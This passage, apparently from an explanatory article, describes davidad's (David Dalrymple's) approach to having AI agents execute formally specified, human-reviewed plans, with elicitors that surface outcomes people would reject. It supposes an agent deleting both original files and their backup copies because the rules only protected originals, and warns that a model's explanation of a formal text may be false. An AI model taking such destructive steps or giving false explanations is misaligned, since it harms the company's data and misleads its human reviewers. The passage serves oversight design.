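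Another option is to write the plan formally from the start and have the agent run that version. This removes the translation step between approval and execution, but people have to understand a formal text. davidad acknowledges people are bad at evaluating formal statements even a few hundred lines long. He hopes the right concepts will make specifications short, and notes that at least three people have reviewed every line of Google's several billion lines of code. AI assistants could help too, but he warns that reading a model's explanation can't replace understanding the formal text, because the explanation may be false.

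Dalrymple also tries to formalize only part of what people want. He compares his formal requirements to laws, which set definite limits on harmful behaviour, and aims for a property that rules out some of the worst outcomes and guarantees a basic minimum. Some of his elicitors would look for outcomes that satisfy the current requirements but that people would probably reject. These outcomes serve the same purpose as a distinguishing case, but they show a disagreement between a formal text and a person instead of between two formal texts.

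For the deletion plan, such a system might find that the agent could verify all 1,000 copies, delete the originals, and then delete the copies to save space. Neither Datalog rule forbids this, because both apply only to originals, so comparing the two rules wouldn't reveal the problem. A reviewer who saw this outcome would add a rule to protect the copies.

Even a formal plan usually starts from a request in ordinary language, such as "move our customers to the new server". Deletion isn't part of that request, so if the plan includes a deletion step, the planner chose to add it, and the reviewer has to decide whether the company wants it.
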